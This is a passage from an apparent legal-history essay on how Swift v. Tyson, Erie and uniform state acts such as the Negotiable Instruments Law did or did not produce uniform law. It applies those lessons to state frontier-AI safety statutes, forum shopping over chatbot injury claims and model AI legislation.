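*Railroad v. Lockwood* (1873) dealt with carriers that made customers sign away claims for negligence. The Court treated the limits on such terms as a matter of general law. The case is close to Dana's problem with the small print on her receipt, and a state might well want to control such contracts for journeys inside its borders.

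In *Baltimore and Ohio Railroad v. Baugh* (1893), the Supreme Court considered whether a railroad had to pay when one employee's carelessness injured another. It held that this, too, was a question of general law, which federal judges could not settle just by reading the Ohio supreme court's decisions. Justice Stephen Field protested that the Constitution preserved the "autonomy and independence of the States". Justice Pierce Butler later pointed out that Field had joined in applying the doctrine for more than twenty-five years before objecting to it.

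*Kuhn v. Fairmont Coal* (1910) was about a deed to minerals. Story had treated land as a local matter, but the parties in *Kuhn* had made their deed before the state's courts ruled authoritatively on what such a deed meant. The majority held that a federal court should therefore decide for itself. Justice Holmes and two colleagues dissented.

Snepp's *The Law Applied in the Federal Courts* lists other exceptions within the supposedly local subjects. A federal court might disregard a state decision that was the only one on the point, or one that overruled an earlier decision under which people had acquired rights. A lawyer thus had to work out whether a question was local and then whether an exception applied.

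These extensions made agreement less likely. Bellia notes that state courts had once thought of bills of exchange as part of a shared general law, but had never thought of injuries or land that way. States also had less to gain from uniformity. A shipbuilder in Boston may refuse a New York bill if New York's law is strange, but a locomotive fireman in Ohio does not need the same injury law as one in Georgia. In the model, if *G* is only $1 million and *C* is still $4 million, a state keeps its own rule even if the federal rule already governs all of its dealings.

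The uncertain boundary between general and local questions was itself a problem. In *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins* (1938), which ended the doctrine, Justice Brandeis noted that a digest of federal cases listed nearly 1,000 decisions on the distinction, or about ten for each year *Swift* was in force. He also quoted Charles Warren, who thought the main effect of *Swift* was to make it hard for businessmen to know which topics it covered.

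Holmes might have tolerated a narrower doctrine. In 1928 he said he would leave *Swift* itself alone but would not let it spread "into new fields". Bellia thinks that if federal courts had kept to unwritten commercial law, the conflict with the states would have been fairly small, because state statutes were steadily taking over that subject. The conflict probably would have been small, but the New York cases suggest that some of it would have remained.

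### Counting the conflicts

Lawyers began to catalogue the disagreements between federal and state decisions in the later nineteenth century. Brandeis cited articles on these conflicts from 1880 and 1882, and a longer list in Holt (1888), *The concurrent jurisdiction of the federal and state courts*, which fills 28 of the book's roughly 240 pages. *Federal Courts and State Decisions*, a later article in the first volume of the *St. Louis Law Review*, set out to gather the Supreme Court's cases on when federal courts had to follow state courts. It reported that no complete collection had ever been made and that the work had been unexpectedly difficult.

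Holt's twenty-eight pages list many conflicts, but they don't show the rate of disagreement, because such lists seldom recorded cases where the courts agreed. The digest's 1,000 decisions have a similar limitation, since a federal court might decide that a question was general and then reach the same answer as the state court. Brandeis was also collecting reasons to overrule *Swift*. The more favourable sample that Keeffe and his colleagues took therefore does not necessarily contradict Holt's list.

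The doctrine probably worked better early on and in commercial law than it did later and in other areas of law. Brandeis cited a federal judge, Augustus Hand, for the view that the Supreme Court's common-law decisions had become less likely to produce uniformity. That view fits the evidence from before the Civil War.

Snepp reports that some defenders of *Swift* valued a different kind of uniformity, arguing that the doctrine gave lawyers a nationwide basis for predicting how a case would come out. A company that could count on being in federal court got something like a single national rule, at least where it was clear that general law applied. Its customers and employees could get a different rule in state court, which is why the doctrine encouraged forum shopping.

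### A test for later schemes

The reasons *Swift* failed to unify the law suggest four questions to ask about any plan to get separate lawmakers to adopt the same rule, including plans for AI law.

- Can anyone overrule a lawmaker that departs from the shared rule? Nobody outside New York could make its courts give up *Stalker*.
- Does a state gain by adopting the rule before most others have? If the largest state does better by keeping its own, it may also hold back the states that deal with it.
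- Do the people who apply the rule think of it as shared? Once judges saw commercial law as the law of a particular state, federal opinions lost much of their force.
- Is it clear what the rule covers? A state may be willing to match a national rule on one subject but not on whatever subjects someone later adds to it.

Whether states adopt a uniform rule depends most on whether Congress or a court can overrule them. If either can, even a state that would rather keep its own rule has to comply. When uniformity depends on persuasion, one large state with a settled rule and little to gain from changing it may be able to prevent it.

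## Forum shopping, from the federal courts under Swift to AI companies today

Because state courts kept their own rules, state and federal courts in the same state could decide the same dispute differently, and a party with a choice of court could pick the more favorable rule. Snepp considers widespread forum shopping the inevitable result of *Swift* and says corporations were especially prone to it.

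### Who could choose

The out-of-state party usually had more control over which court heard the case. Suppose a Tennessean and a Kentuckian have a dispute in Kentucky. If the federal rule favours the Tennessean, she can file in federal court, or move the case there if the Kentuckian sues her in a Kentucky court first. If the federal rule favours the Kentuckian, he can be sure of getting it only if he is the one suing. If she sues him in a Kentucky court, he has to stay there because, as Young notes, defendants cannot remove a case from their own state's courts.

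According to the Federal Judicial Center, the law treated a corporation as a citizen only of the state that had incorporated it, so a railroad with tracks in ten states could count as an outsider in nine of them. General law also tended to favour corporate defendants. In *Baugh*, for example, it included the fellow-servant rule, which freed an employer from liability when one employee's carelessness injured another. Ohio's courts made an exception if the careless employee was the injured worker's superior. A worker hurt by his boss's mistake could therefore win in an Ohio court, but an out-of-state railroad could move his case to federal court, where he would lose.

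According to a footnote in Justice Brandeis's *Erie* opinion (reproduced on FindLaw), an out-of-state plaintiff could sometimes drop a case and start again in federal court even after losing a point of law in the state's highest court.

### A Kentucky taxi company becomes a Tennessee one

A local company could also turn itself into an out-of-state company. The Brown and Yellow taxi company of Bowling Green, Kentucky, had a contract with the Louisville and Nashville Railroad. The contract gave the company the sole right to look for customers on the trains and at the station, and a place to park while it waited. Federal courts enforced such contracts, but Kentucky's highest court had refused to since 1892, partly because they gave one firm a practical monopoly.

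In September 1925 Brown and Yellow's shareholders set up a company of the same name in Tennessee, transferred the business to it and dissolved the Kentucky company. The new company signed a similar contract with the railroad and sued two months later in federal court in Kentucky. The defendants were the railroad and Black and White, a Kentucky taxi company that had been looking for customers at the station. Although the railroad was a defendant, its representatives had helped arrange the move to Tennessee so that a federal court would hear the dispute.

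A federal statute required judges to dismiss a case if someone had "improperly or collusively" created the parties to get it into federal court. In *Black and White Taxicab* (1928), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Brown and Yellow had not done so. Justice Butler wrote for the majority that the transfer to the Tennessee company was real, and that courts would not ask why the owners had made it. The Court then treated the contract as a question of general law and upheld an order barring Black and White from interfering with it.

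Butler had a good argument about what the common law was. He cited decisions from more than a dozen states that supported the federal rule, and found only Indiana and Mississippi clearly agreed with Kentucky. But Kentucky's courts had kept their rule for more than thirty-five years, and the decision did not require them to change it. If Black and White had held the same contract, it could not have enforced it against another Kentucky company, so the law in Bowling Green now favoured taxi companies incorporated in other states.

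Besides attacking *Swift* in general, Justice Holmes's dissent gave a narrower reason to rule for Black and White. The case was about how a railroad with a Kentucky charter could use land in Kentucky, and federal courts had often followed settled state decisions on property and public policy. Brandeis, who joined the dissent, later wrote that criticism of *Swift* became widespread after the case.

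### Tompkins goes to New York

Individuals could shop for courts too. Early on July 27, 1934, Harry Tompkins, a factory worker, was walking home on a footpath beside the Erie Railroad's tracks in Hughestown, Pennsylvania, when an open door on a passing train hit him and severed his arm. Pennsylvania's courts treated a person on such a path as a trespasser, to whom the railroad owed almost no duty of care. The railroad conceded that courts in most other states had decided against its position.

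The railroad was a New York corporation, so Tompkins could sue it in federal court. Young, drawing on the historian Edward Purcell, explains that Tompkins went to federal court to avoid Pennsylvania's rule, and chose the one in New York because the federal appeals court there readily applied general law. The appeals court that covered Pennsylvania was more inclined to follow state decisions. *Swift* had therefore not made even the federal courts uniform.

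A jury awarded Tompkins $30,000, and the appeals court in New York upheld the award without deciding what Pennsylvania's law was. The court looked for the general rule in federal decisions, in cases from Texas, Kentucky, North Carolina and Missouri, and in a summary of injury law by the American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers and judges.

This put the railroad's lawyer in an awkward position, because *Swift* usually helped railroads. According to the Federal Judicial Center, he therefore did not ask the Supreme Court to overrule it. He argued only that federal courts should follow state decisions that had established a clear rule, as he said Pennsylvania's had.

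### Why the Court gave up on *Swift*

The Supreme Court overruled *Swift* anyway, in April 1938, by six votes to two. Brandeis wrote that the benefits expected from the doctrine never came, and that the search for national uniformity had prevented uniformity within each state. People's rights depended on which court heard their case, and the out-of-state party often chose the court. Diversity jurisdiction was meant to protect out-of-state parties from local prejudice, but *Swift* had let them discriminate against the state's own citizens.

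These complaints are closely connected, because forum shopping resulted from the failure of state and federal courts to converge. If Pennsylvania's courts had adopted the general rule on footpaths, Tompkins would have had little reason to go to New York, and if Kentucky's had adopted the one on station contracts, Brown and Yellow could have stayed in Kentucky. Forum shopping was worst where state courts were most attached to their own rules.

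Brandeis rested the decision on the Constitution rather than on these practical problems. He wrote that the Court would not have abandoned such an old doctrine if only the meaning of section 34 had been at stake. He declared that "there is no federal general common law" and that neither Congress nor the federal courts had the power to declare common-law rules for a state. Justice Stanley Reed agreed that *Swift* had misread section 34 but saw no need to call the doctrine unconstitutional.

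Butler, who had written the *Taxicab* opinion, dissented with Justice James McReynolds. He pointed out that nobody had raised a constitutional question in the case. Congress had left section 34 unchanged since 1789, which he took as acceptance of the Court's reading. The lawyers had not had a chance to address Charles Warren's research on the section, and Butler thought that research was only meant to be suggestive. He also thought the Court was ignoring a 1937 statute that gave the federal government a right to be heard when the constitutionality of an act of Congress was in doubt.

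Butler's objections to the procedure are strong, since the Court overturned almost a century of precedent without asking for argument on its main reason. But they do little to weaken Brandeis's account of the harm. Butler would also have ruled against Tompkins, on the ground that Tompkins had seen the train coming and had time to step aside. None of the eight justices who took part would have let the $30,000 verdict stand. The case went back to the appeals court, which applied Pennsylvania law, and Tompkins got nothing.

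### From choosing a court system to choosing a state

*Erie* required federal courts to follow state law but did not explain how to decide which state's law to follow. Snepp notes that Brandeis seems to have assumed that Pennsylvania law governed Tompkins's case, although the trial was in New York.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Klaxon Co. v. Stentor Co.* (1941) filled this gap. Stentor, a New York company, sued Klaxon, a Delaware company, for breach of contract in the federal court in Delaware and won. It then asked for interest for the period before the judgment, which New York law allowed and Delaware law did not. The appeals court decided for itself that New York's law applied. The Supreme Court held that federal courts must instead use the choice-of-law rules of the state they sit in, so the federal court in Delaware had to apply whichever state's law a Delaware state court would have applied.

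*Klaxon* protected uniformity within each state, but it also made the plaintiff's choice of state more important. Sherry (2011), in *Wrong, Out of Step, and Pernicious*, argues that *Erie* is worse than any of the decisions usually named as the Supreme Court's worst, partly because of forum shopping between states.

In Law & Liberty's *Unplug Erie Railroad*, Michael Greve calls for the Court to overrule *Erie*. He believes that the Constitution kept governments in check by making states compete, and that *Erie* helped turn the states into a cartel. Young quotes his complaint that *Erie* guaranteed plaintiffs a state's law and *Klaxon* let them pick the state. *International Shoe* (1945) then allowed a state's courts to hear cases against companies with only "minimum contacts" there. In Greve's view, a company that did business nationally could now be sued almost anywhere, under a law the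 plaintiff had chosen.

Later changes in state law strengthened this argument. Courts had traditionally decided which state's law to apply by territory. In an injury case that usually meant the law of the place of the injury, so a plaintiff gained little by suing elsewhere. From the 1960s many courts instead weighed each state's interest in the dispute. *The Real Risk of Forum Shopping* cites a 1992 statistical study by Patrick Borchers, who found that courts using any of the modern approaches were much more likely to apply their own state's law.

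Young replies that differences between states are the essence of a federal system, and that the available remedies would not work well. Federal courts could develop their own choice-of-law rules, but he expects they would copy the popular approach of weighing interests. A federal court in Delaware would probably still choose Delaware law, and one in New York would choose New York law.

A more drastic solution would be a single federal common law that also bound state courts. The Supreme Court did this for maritime law in *Southern Pacific v. Jensen* (1917), which denied state workers' compensation to the family of a longshoreman killed while loading a ship. Courts have struggled ever since to decide which maritime matters state law may still govern, and Young thinks the confusion would be far worse on land. Federal appeals courts also disagree with one another, and the Supreme Court would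 not have time to settle every dispute about contracts and injuries.

Young's reply is a good defence of *Erie* against anyone who wants to return to *Swift*. Plaintiffs could already shop between states under *Swift*, since state courts kept different rules, and Tompkins picked New York over Pennsylvania. The reply is a weaker defence of *Klaxon*, because federal courts could use territorial choice-of-law rules, which Young himself prefers, and plaintiffs would then gain less by suing far from home.

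Greve's complaint is also less true than it was. Young suggested that the Court could help interstate businesses by rethinking *International Shoe*, and the Court soon made it harder to sue them far from home. Since *Daimler AG v. Bauman* (2014), generally only a company's home states, usually where it is incorporated and where it has its headquarters, can hear suits over its conduct regardless of where it occurred. In other states, a suit normally needs some connection to the company's dealings there.

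### What an AI developer could change

A developer that dislikes a state's AI safety law might try to change which court hears its case, where it is incorporated, where it builds its models, or which states it offers them in.

AI developers would gain very little from a different court. The AI safety laws are statutes, which federal courts would have had to apply even under *Swift*. Developers also have little say over which court hears a case, because only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The California and New York laws don't give private individuals a right to sue either, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). A state is not a citizen of any state, so diversity jurisdiction does not cover its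 lawsuits.

Reincorporating in another state, as Brown and Yellow did, would not work either, because the laws identify a large frontier developer by the computing power it uses and its revenue, regardless of where it is incorporated. A developer also could not avoid the Illinois law by moving its models into a small new subsidiary, because the $500 million revenue threshold includes affiliates' revenue.

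Moving its headquarters may not free a developer from a state's law. New York's law covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, and Illinois's law has a similar reach. If a developer moves its offices, researchers and computers from New York to Texas but still offers its model to New Yorkers, it presumably still deploys the model in New York and keeps its duties under New York's law.

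California's law has no such clause, as MultiState points out, and most of the major developers are in California. The text is therefore less clear about whether a developer could escape the law by leaving the state. But leaving would gain it little, since it would have similar duties in New York and Illinois as long as it had customers there. The Constitution may limit a state's power to regulate business elsewhere, and MultiState thinks New York's clause could help that state's law survive a challenge on that ground.

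A developer could avoid the New York and Illinois laws by withdrawing from those states, but that would be expensive. If a developer had $2 billion in yearly revenue, 4% of it from Illinois, and complying with the Illinois law cost $5 million a year, withdrawing would sacrifice $80 million in revenue to save $5 million. Violating the Illinois law might be more tempting, since the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Withdrawal would become more likely if a state banned a profitable feature or exposed developers to very large damages.

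### Why one product may follow the strictest rule

California allows 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. A developer that stays in all three states can meet these deadlines by reporting such incidents within 72 hours. Latham & Watkins expects developers that already comply with the California and New York laws to need only modest adjustments for most of the Illinois law, apart from its audit requirement.

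The strictest rules can come from different states. A developer might follow New York's reporting deadline and Illinois's audit rule nationwide, making its practice stricter than either California's or New York's law requires. Common practice is also more likely to last when two states have the same strict rule. If New York repealed its 72-hour deadline, developers would still have to meet the same deadline in Illinois.

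Some safety work is hard to divide by state. A developer usually offers the same model across the country, so it cannot easily test the model more carefully for people in Chicago than for people in Cleveland. Published documents can also be read in any state. From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year and to post a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report on their websites, where people in Ohio will be able to read them even if Ohio never passes such a law.

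The incentives are therefore very different from those under *Swift*. Brown and Yellow could avoid Kentucky's rule by using the federal one. A developer that serves both California and New York has to obey both states' laws, so each further state can only add to its duties.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an emerging common model for regulating frontier developers. Danny Tobey, a partner at the law firm DLA Piper, says in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* that the California and New York laws may become a "de facto federal standard".

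That is plausible for testing, internal procedures and published documents. It is less plausible for reports to government, because a developer has no obvious reason to send an incident report to a state that has not asked for one. The rules must also be compatible. If one state required a model to refuse certain questions and another required it to answer them, the company would have to offer two versions or leave one of the states.

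### Where the choice of court still matters

State attorneys general sued OpenAI in 2026, and the company also faces private lawsuits over alleged injuries. Such cases can rest on a state's general consumer protection or personal injury law, without any AI safety statute. Young thinks these are also the areas of law that worry national businesses most.

An attorney general will usually sue in the state's own courts and under its own law. The company may be able to move the case to federal court if the case raises a federal question. It would then get a different judge, jury and procedure, but after *Erie* the federal judge must still apply state law to the state's claims. The company may care more that several attorneys general can sue over the same product, and that each state's courts can reach their own conclusion.

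A private plaintiff has more choice. Suppose Omar, who lives in East, ends up in hospital after following medical advice from a chatbot made by a company based in West. East's courts treat a chatbot as a product, so the company can be liable for a defect even if the company was careful. West's courts require proof of carelessness. Each state's courts apply their own law to cases like Omar's. He can probably sue in either state, so he chooses East.

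If Omar files in a state court in East, the company can probably move the case to the federal court there, but *Erie* and *Klaxon* require that court to apply the same rule the state court would. Under *Swift*, the federal court might have applied a rule more favorable to the company. If West's law were better for Omar, he could sue in state court there instead, and the company could not remove the case because West is its home state.

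The company's terms of service might already require users to sue in West. *Erie and Forum Selection Clauses* explains that enforcing such a clause can change the procedure, the law that applies and the cost of the case, and that some plaintiffs may give up. The article also argues that *Erie*'s logic favors using state law to decide whether the clause is enforceable. Such clauses give companies some of the choice that diversity jurisdiction gave them under *Swift*. They are less likely to affect an attorney general, who has not agreed to the terms.

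If thousands of people like Omar sued in federal courts around the country, the courts could send the cases to a single judge for the stages before trial. Under *Klaxon*, that judge might have to apply many states' laws. Clopton reports in *Horizontal Choice of Law in Federal Court* that some scholars want courts to abandon *Klaxon* in such litigation. That could let the judge apply one state's law to every claim, which would make the outcome more uniform even if no other state had adopted that law.

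### No general federal law of AI injuries

Before 1938, a federal judge could have treated Omar's claim as a question of general law, as the Supreme Court treated the injured worker's claim in *Baugh*. Federal judges might then have developed their own national law on injuries caused by AI.

*Erie* rules this out. If East's courts had not decided whether a chatbot is a product, a federal judge could predict how they would rule, but East's highest court could reject that prediction in the next case.

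Federal judges still make common law in a few narrow areas. Young cites *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), in which the Supreme Court created a defence for military contractors against some state-law injury claims. A company that built an AI system to the military's specifications might try to use that defence, but it would not help the maker of Omar's chatbot.

On Young's reading of *Erie*, Congress could pass a national liability law for AI, but federal judges could not create one while they waited for Congress to act. He argues that the problem with *Swift* was that federal courts had no general power to make law, and that Congress had the power to enact the rule in dispute. Brandeis's statement that Congress cannot declare common-law rules for a state might suggest that such a law would be unconstitutional, but Young rejects that reading.

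## Uniform statutes that states choose to adopt

State legislatures can create a common rule by each passing the same text, without Congress or the federal courts. Lawyers tried this method in the 1890s, after judges had disagreed for fifty years about the question in *Swift*. Within about thirty years, nearly every state had adopted Story's answer by statute.

### How a uniform act becomes law

A uniform act is a model statute that its drafters want every state to pass in the same words. Most such acts come from the Uniform Law Commission (ULC), founded in 1892. The states appoint its more than 300 members, who are lawyers, judges and law professors.

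A study committee of the Uniform Law Commission (ULC) first considers whether an area of law needs a uniform act and whether one is feasible, according to the ULC's *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees* (2026). If the ULC goes ahead, several commissioners draft the act with a reporter, usually a law professor. According to the ULC's *Drafting Committees* page, anyone may attend their meetings and join the discussion, and interested groups may send observers. The full ULC then debates the draft, often at more than one annual meeting. Each state casts one final vote, and an act needs at least twenty votes to pass.

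An approved act becomes law only in states that adopt it. Commissioners must persuade their own legislatures, which may change the words or do nothing. Stradley Ronon's *Uniform Law Commission Approves Four New Acts at Annual Meeting* (2026) follows several acts through the Pennsylvania legislature. One, on court judgments against consumers in debt, had been with a committee since March 2025, and the law firm expected it to pass only with changes that satisfied a Philadelphia legal aid group. A police union and some prosecutors opposed another, which would require police to record interrogations. But all fifty states adopted a 1983 act that lets adults hold investments for children.

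### The Negotiable Instruments Law

In 1896 the commissioners recommended the Negotiable Instruments Law, a code for bills of exchange, promissory notes and cheques. *The Uniform Commercial Code Comes of Age* reports that fifteen states had adopted it by December 1900, when James Barr Ames, the dean of Harvard Law School, attacked it in the *Harvard Law Review*. States kept adopting it, and in 1925 a federal appeals court described it as in force in "well nigh" all of them (quoted in Fordham, *The Federal Courts and the Construction of Uniform State Laws*, 1929).

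Sources disagree about whether every state adopted the Uniform Negotiable Instruments Act. Anstine (1933), in *Requirement of Certainty in Negotiable Instruments*, wrote as if they all had. The Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' official notes from 1947, *Uniform Negotiable Instruments Act*, counted 53 states and territories that had adopted it but reported that Vermont had not. On either account, nearly every state had adopted the act after about thirty years.

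Section 25 of the law dealt with the question in *Swift* by providing that an "antecedent or pre-existing debt constitutes value". If Tyson had accepted his bill in 1900 instead of 1836, New York's statute would have supported Swift's claim.

New York enacted the law in 1897, a year after the commissioners recommended it, and Pennsylvania followed in 1901. These were the two states Justice Clifford had most wanted to persuade in 1880. New York's judges had felt bound by *Stalker* and earlier cases, but its legislators could drop the rule.

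The law also settled many questions with one vote, which probably made it easier for states to accept. As an invented example, suppose New York gains $1 million a year from matching other states on each of ten questions, but the uniform answers to two of them cost it $4 million each. New York would refuse either of those two answers alone, but it would accept all ten together, for a gain of $10 million and a cost of $8 million. The real law had almost 200 sections, and a state that gave up a favourite rule in one of them got a common rule on everything else.

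### New York's judges and the new text

For several years, New York's courts interpreted the statute as keeping their old rule. Section 25 left them some room for this because it did not mention a creditor who took a note only as security for an old debt, the issue that had most divided the states.

In *Brewster v. Schrader* (1899), a New York judge held that the section plainly covered security and had changed the state's law. *The Attitude of the Courts with Reference to an Antecedent Debt* (Eaton, 1914) reports that he complained about lawyers who looked for hidden meanings in simple words. But in 1903 an appeals court overruled him in *Sutherland v. Mead*. The court followed *Bay v. Coddington* and held that a creditor gave value only by cancelling the old debt.

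In a 1907 case, for example, a company took a note in exchange for $300 in cash and a $100 credit on an old account. The court held that the company had not given value for the $100, because nothing showed that the credit had discharged the debt or given the debtor more time. The same year, New York's highest court affirmed a similar decision, citing *Bay v. Coddington* but not the statute. Eaton thought the lower court's remarks on old debts in that case were unnecessary to the result, but they still encouraged other judges to keep the old rule.

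New York's courts gradually accepted the statutory change, which the legislature had voted for in 1897. In *Broderick & Bascom Rope Co. v. McGrath* (1913), Margaret McGrath had paid for a steam hammer with a note, and the seller had used the note to pay an old debt to the rope company. McGrath had evidence that the hammer was not as promised and that she had sent it back, but the New York Supreme Court held that this was no defence against the rope company. It explained that recent cases had accepted the change "without expressly overruling" the earlier ones.

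Courts elsewhere made similar mistakes. A Missouri court held in 1910 that a creditor who took a note only as security had not given value, relying on an 1897 case that predated the state's statute. A year later another Missouri decision held the opposite, citing cases from several other states.

Eaton found 86 cases to which section 25 applied, and in 35 of them the court did not cite it. He counted only four opinions that cited other decisions under the law, although his own summaries describe a few more. He complained that New York's judges had treated the statute "as if it were only a law of the State of New York". He put much of the blame on lawyers, who often left the statute out of their briefs.

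These figures make the law look less effective than it was. Many of the judges who ignored section 25 still reached the result it required, because their states' older cases already supported the majority rule. For example, all the Kentucky decisions on Eaton's list treated an old debt as value. The law mattered most in states such as New York, whose courts had to change their position, and it worked slowly there.

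Better wording also helped. When Illinois enacted section 25, it added that an old debt counted whether the creditor took the note in payment or as security. This addition departed from the uniform text but made the uniform result more certain. The drafters of later uniform acts on sales, warehouse receipts and bills of lading used similar language.

### Two readings of one law

In August 1925 a borrower named Fried signed six notes in Miami for $1,000 each. The notes eventually reached the Burns Mortgage Company, which sued Fried in a federal court in Pennsylvania. Under Pennsylvania procedure the company could sue in its own name only if the notes were negotiable, meaning that they could circulate with the protection Swift had wanted. To be negotiable, a note had to promise "a sum certain in money".

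Fried's notes carried 7% interest, payable every six months, and 10% on any interest that was late. If a $35 interest payment was a year overdue, Fried owed another $3.50 on it, while the $1,000 principal continued to accrue interest at 7%.

Florida and Pennsylvania had both adopted the Negotiable Instruments Law, with the same wording on a sum certain. But in *First National Bank of Miami v. Bosler*, Pennsylvania's highest court had held that a similar Florida note was not negotiable. That note carried 8% interest until paid in full, and also 10% on "deferred payments". A borrower who failed to repay $1,000 on time might owe interest of either $80 or $100 a year, and the court thought this made the sum uncertain. According to Anstine, nobody had proved what Florida's law was, so the Pennsylvania court applied its own state's version. A trial court in Miami later held a similar note negotiable.

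Federal judges then had to decide which reading, if either, to follow. In October 1932, two judges in Pennsylvania took different approaches within a week. One held that Florida's statute governed. The other agreed with *Bosler* and said he would not be bound by a contrary Florida decision, even from an appeals court, because the question was one of general law.

The second judge was extending *Swift* to a statute, which Story had not done. Some federal courts reasoned that a uniform act merely codified the general commercial law, so they could interpret it independently. Fordham had warned against this idea in 1929, though he found only one case, from Georgia in 1907, in which a federal court had adopted a reading contrary to the state court's. He argued that independent federal readings would create uniformity only among federal courts, because state judges were unlikely to follow them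 and many might resent the pressure.

The appeals court in Fried's case took the approach that Fordham opposed, deciding from general principles of commercial law that the notes were not negotiable. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed in *Burns Mortgage Co. v. Fried* (1934), four years before *Erie*. Florida's statute governed because Fried had made the notes in Florida and they were payable there. Federal judges had to read the statute as Florida's highest court did, "as if the state court's decision were literally incorporated into the enactment". It made no difference that the statute dealt with commercial law or restated older rules.

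But Florida's highest court had not ruled on Fried's kind of note. It had approved notes with regular interest payments, without considering extra interest on late payments. So the U.S. Supreme Court looked at how other states had read the same sections. Courts in Montana, South Dakota and Washington had held similar notes negotiable, so it held Fried's note negotiable too, "until the Supreme Court of Florida holds otherwise".

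The decision left *Bosler* in place. The justices thought Fried's notes were clearer than the *Bosler* note because Fried's applied the 10% rate only to late interest. That makes the conflict between the two states narrower than it first appears. But if Florida's highest court had considered the *Bosler* note and found it negotiable, no court could have made the two states agree.

Uniform interpretation therefore still depended on state judges reading one another's opinions, as it had before the Civil War, but the statute gave them a better reason to do so. In *Felt v. Bush* (1912), Utah's highest court considered whether a creditor who took a note only as security had given value. The court said it had a "plain duty" to follow the many decisions from other states under the same law. It called the question one of business expediency, on which a single answer mattered more than the fairest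 one. New York's judges in 1843 had no shared statute from which to infer that their legislature wanted them to match other states.

### Why some uniform acts spread

The number of states that adopt a uniform act varies enormously.

| Uniform act | States that adopted it |
|---|---|
| Negotiable Instruments Law (1896) | 15 in four years, nearly all in about thirty |
| Uniform Sales Act (1906) | 34 by 1947 |
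| Uniform Commercial Code (1952) | All 50, though Louisiana left out some parts |
| Uniform Transfers to Minors Act (1983) | All 50 |
| Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999) | Nearly all; New York kept its own statute |
| Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (1999) | 2, Virginia and Maryland |

The Uniform Commercial Code, which the ULC wrote with the American Law Institute (ALI), replaced both of the older commercial laws in the table. It expressly provides that a creditor gives value by taking a note either in payment of an old debt or as security for one, which closed the gap that New York's judges had used. The two organisations maintain the Code, and in 2026 they set up a joint committee on who should bear losses from fraudulent cheques and wire transfers. The committee can propose amendments or new official commentary. Commentary does not bind judges, but it gives courts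 in different states the same explanation of a disputed provision.

A study of the Uniform Sales Act, whose abstract appears on Legal History Blog (2008), found that a state's decision to adopt the act was influenced by whether its neighbours had. Manufacturers also influenced adoption, especially in the few states that adopted the act early. It then spread across most of the country except the South. The influence of neighbours fits the idea that a state gains more from a common rule when the places it trades with already have it.

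The two acts are useful to compare because the ULC approved both in 1999 and both dealt with electronic commerce. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act established that a contract or signature is not invalid just because it is electronic. Few people had reason to oppose that, and the federal E-SIGN Act gave states another reason to adopt the official text.

The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act set rules for software licences, and buyers and sellers wanted different rules. It began as a proposed new part of the Uniform Commercial Code. *Uniformity, Choice of Law and Software Sales* (Kobayashi and Ribstein, 1999) reports that academics, consumer groups and some industry groups strongly criticised the drafts from the beginning. The ALI withdrew from the project, and the ULC issued the text as a separate act. Iowa and a few other states passed laws to protect their residents from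 contracts that relied on it.

Ribstein and Kobayashi (1996), in *An Economic Analysis of Uniform State Laws*, compared the likely costs and benefits of uniformity for the ULC's proposals. They found that states tended to adopt the proposals for which uniformity was worthwhile. But they also found that the ULC proposed many acts for which uniformity wasn't worthwhile, and that some of these passed because of its influence. On this view, a low adoption count may mean that states were right to reject an act.

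The explanation fits the Negotiable Instruments Law well, since notes crossed state lines and buyers needed to know what they were getting. It is less convincing for software. Companies also sold software across the country, so uniform licensing rules should have been valuable too, but the people who expected to lose from these particular rules organised against them. Uniformity does not help an act much if important groups cannot agree on what the rule should be.

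States may also reach similar laws without a uniform act. Kobayashi and Ribstein (1996), in *Evolution and Spontaneous Uniformity*, studied state laws on limited liability companies, which combine features of partnerships and corporations. States had developed these laws without central guidance, yet the laws had become significantly uniform where the benefits of uniformity exceeded the costs.

### Model laws on AI

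The Uniform Law Commission (ULC) has not proposed an act on frontier AI. In April 2026 its *Study Committees* page listed only one committee with artificial intelligence in its title, and that committee deals with state governments' own use of AI. The ULC announced it in September 2023, and it was still a study committee more than two years later. Its remit, as quoted by the Consumer Data Industry Association, includes buying AI tools, auditing them and preventing bias.

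The ULC's other recent projects suggest it has different priorities. In February 2026 it announced new committees on deed fraud, the ownership of pets after divorce and whether shops must accept cash. The four acts it approved that July dealt with trusts and estates, Native American child welfare, work licences for military families and property held for children.

The American Law Institute (ALI) is developing principles, rather than a statute, on who should pay when an AI system causes harm. It approved the project in October 2024, according to its *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* explains that the project covers bodily injury and property damage, and that the principles will be based on the common law. Mark Geistfeld, one of the two law professors leading the project, said when it began that there were not yet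 enough court decisions to summarise. The project was still under way in the summer of 2026, and members did not vote on a draft of it that May, according to the American Law Institute's *ALI Reporter* (2026).

This project is more like Story's method than like the Negotiable Instruments Law. Judges may follow the principles if they find them persuasive, but no legislature will have required them to. A court in East could use the principles to help decide Omar's claim against the chatbot company, while West's courts could read them and keep their own rule.

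Campaign groups also write model laws, with very different aims. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has published a state bill that would make frontier models products under product liability law and treat their developers as the manufacturers unless someone else had substantially altered the model. If East and West both passed it, a claim like Omar's over a frontier model would start from the same rule in either state. The *State AI Policy Toolkit* from ALEC, a conservative group of state legislators, instead urges states to build expertise "before reflexively regulating". One of its model acts would create a state AI office that could temporarily relax existing rules for companies.

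Some state lawmakers have also tried to work together directly. In an open letter, IAPP's *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation*, a multistate group of policymakers said it planned to release draft model bills for 2025. But it warned that state laws might still differ, and that a model bill by one member did not have the others' endorsement. The ULC's process is slower, but it produces one text supported by twenty or more state delegations.

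### Whether states could use a compact

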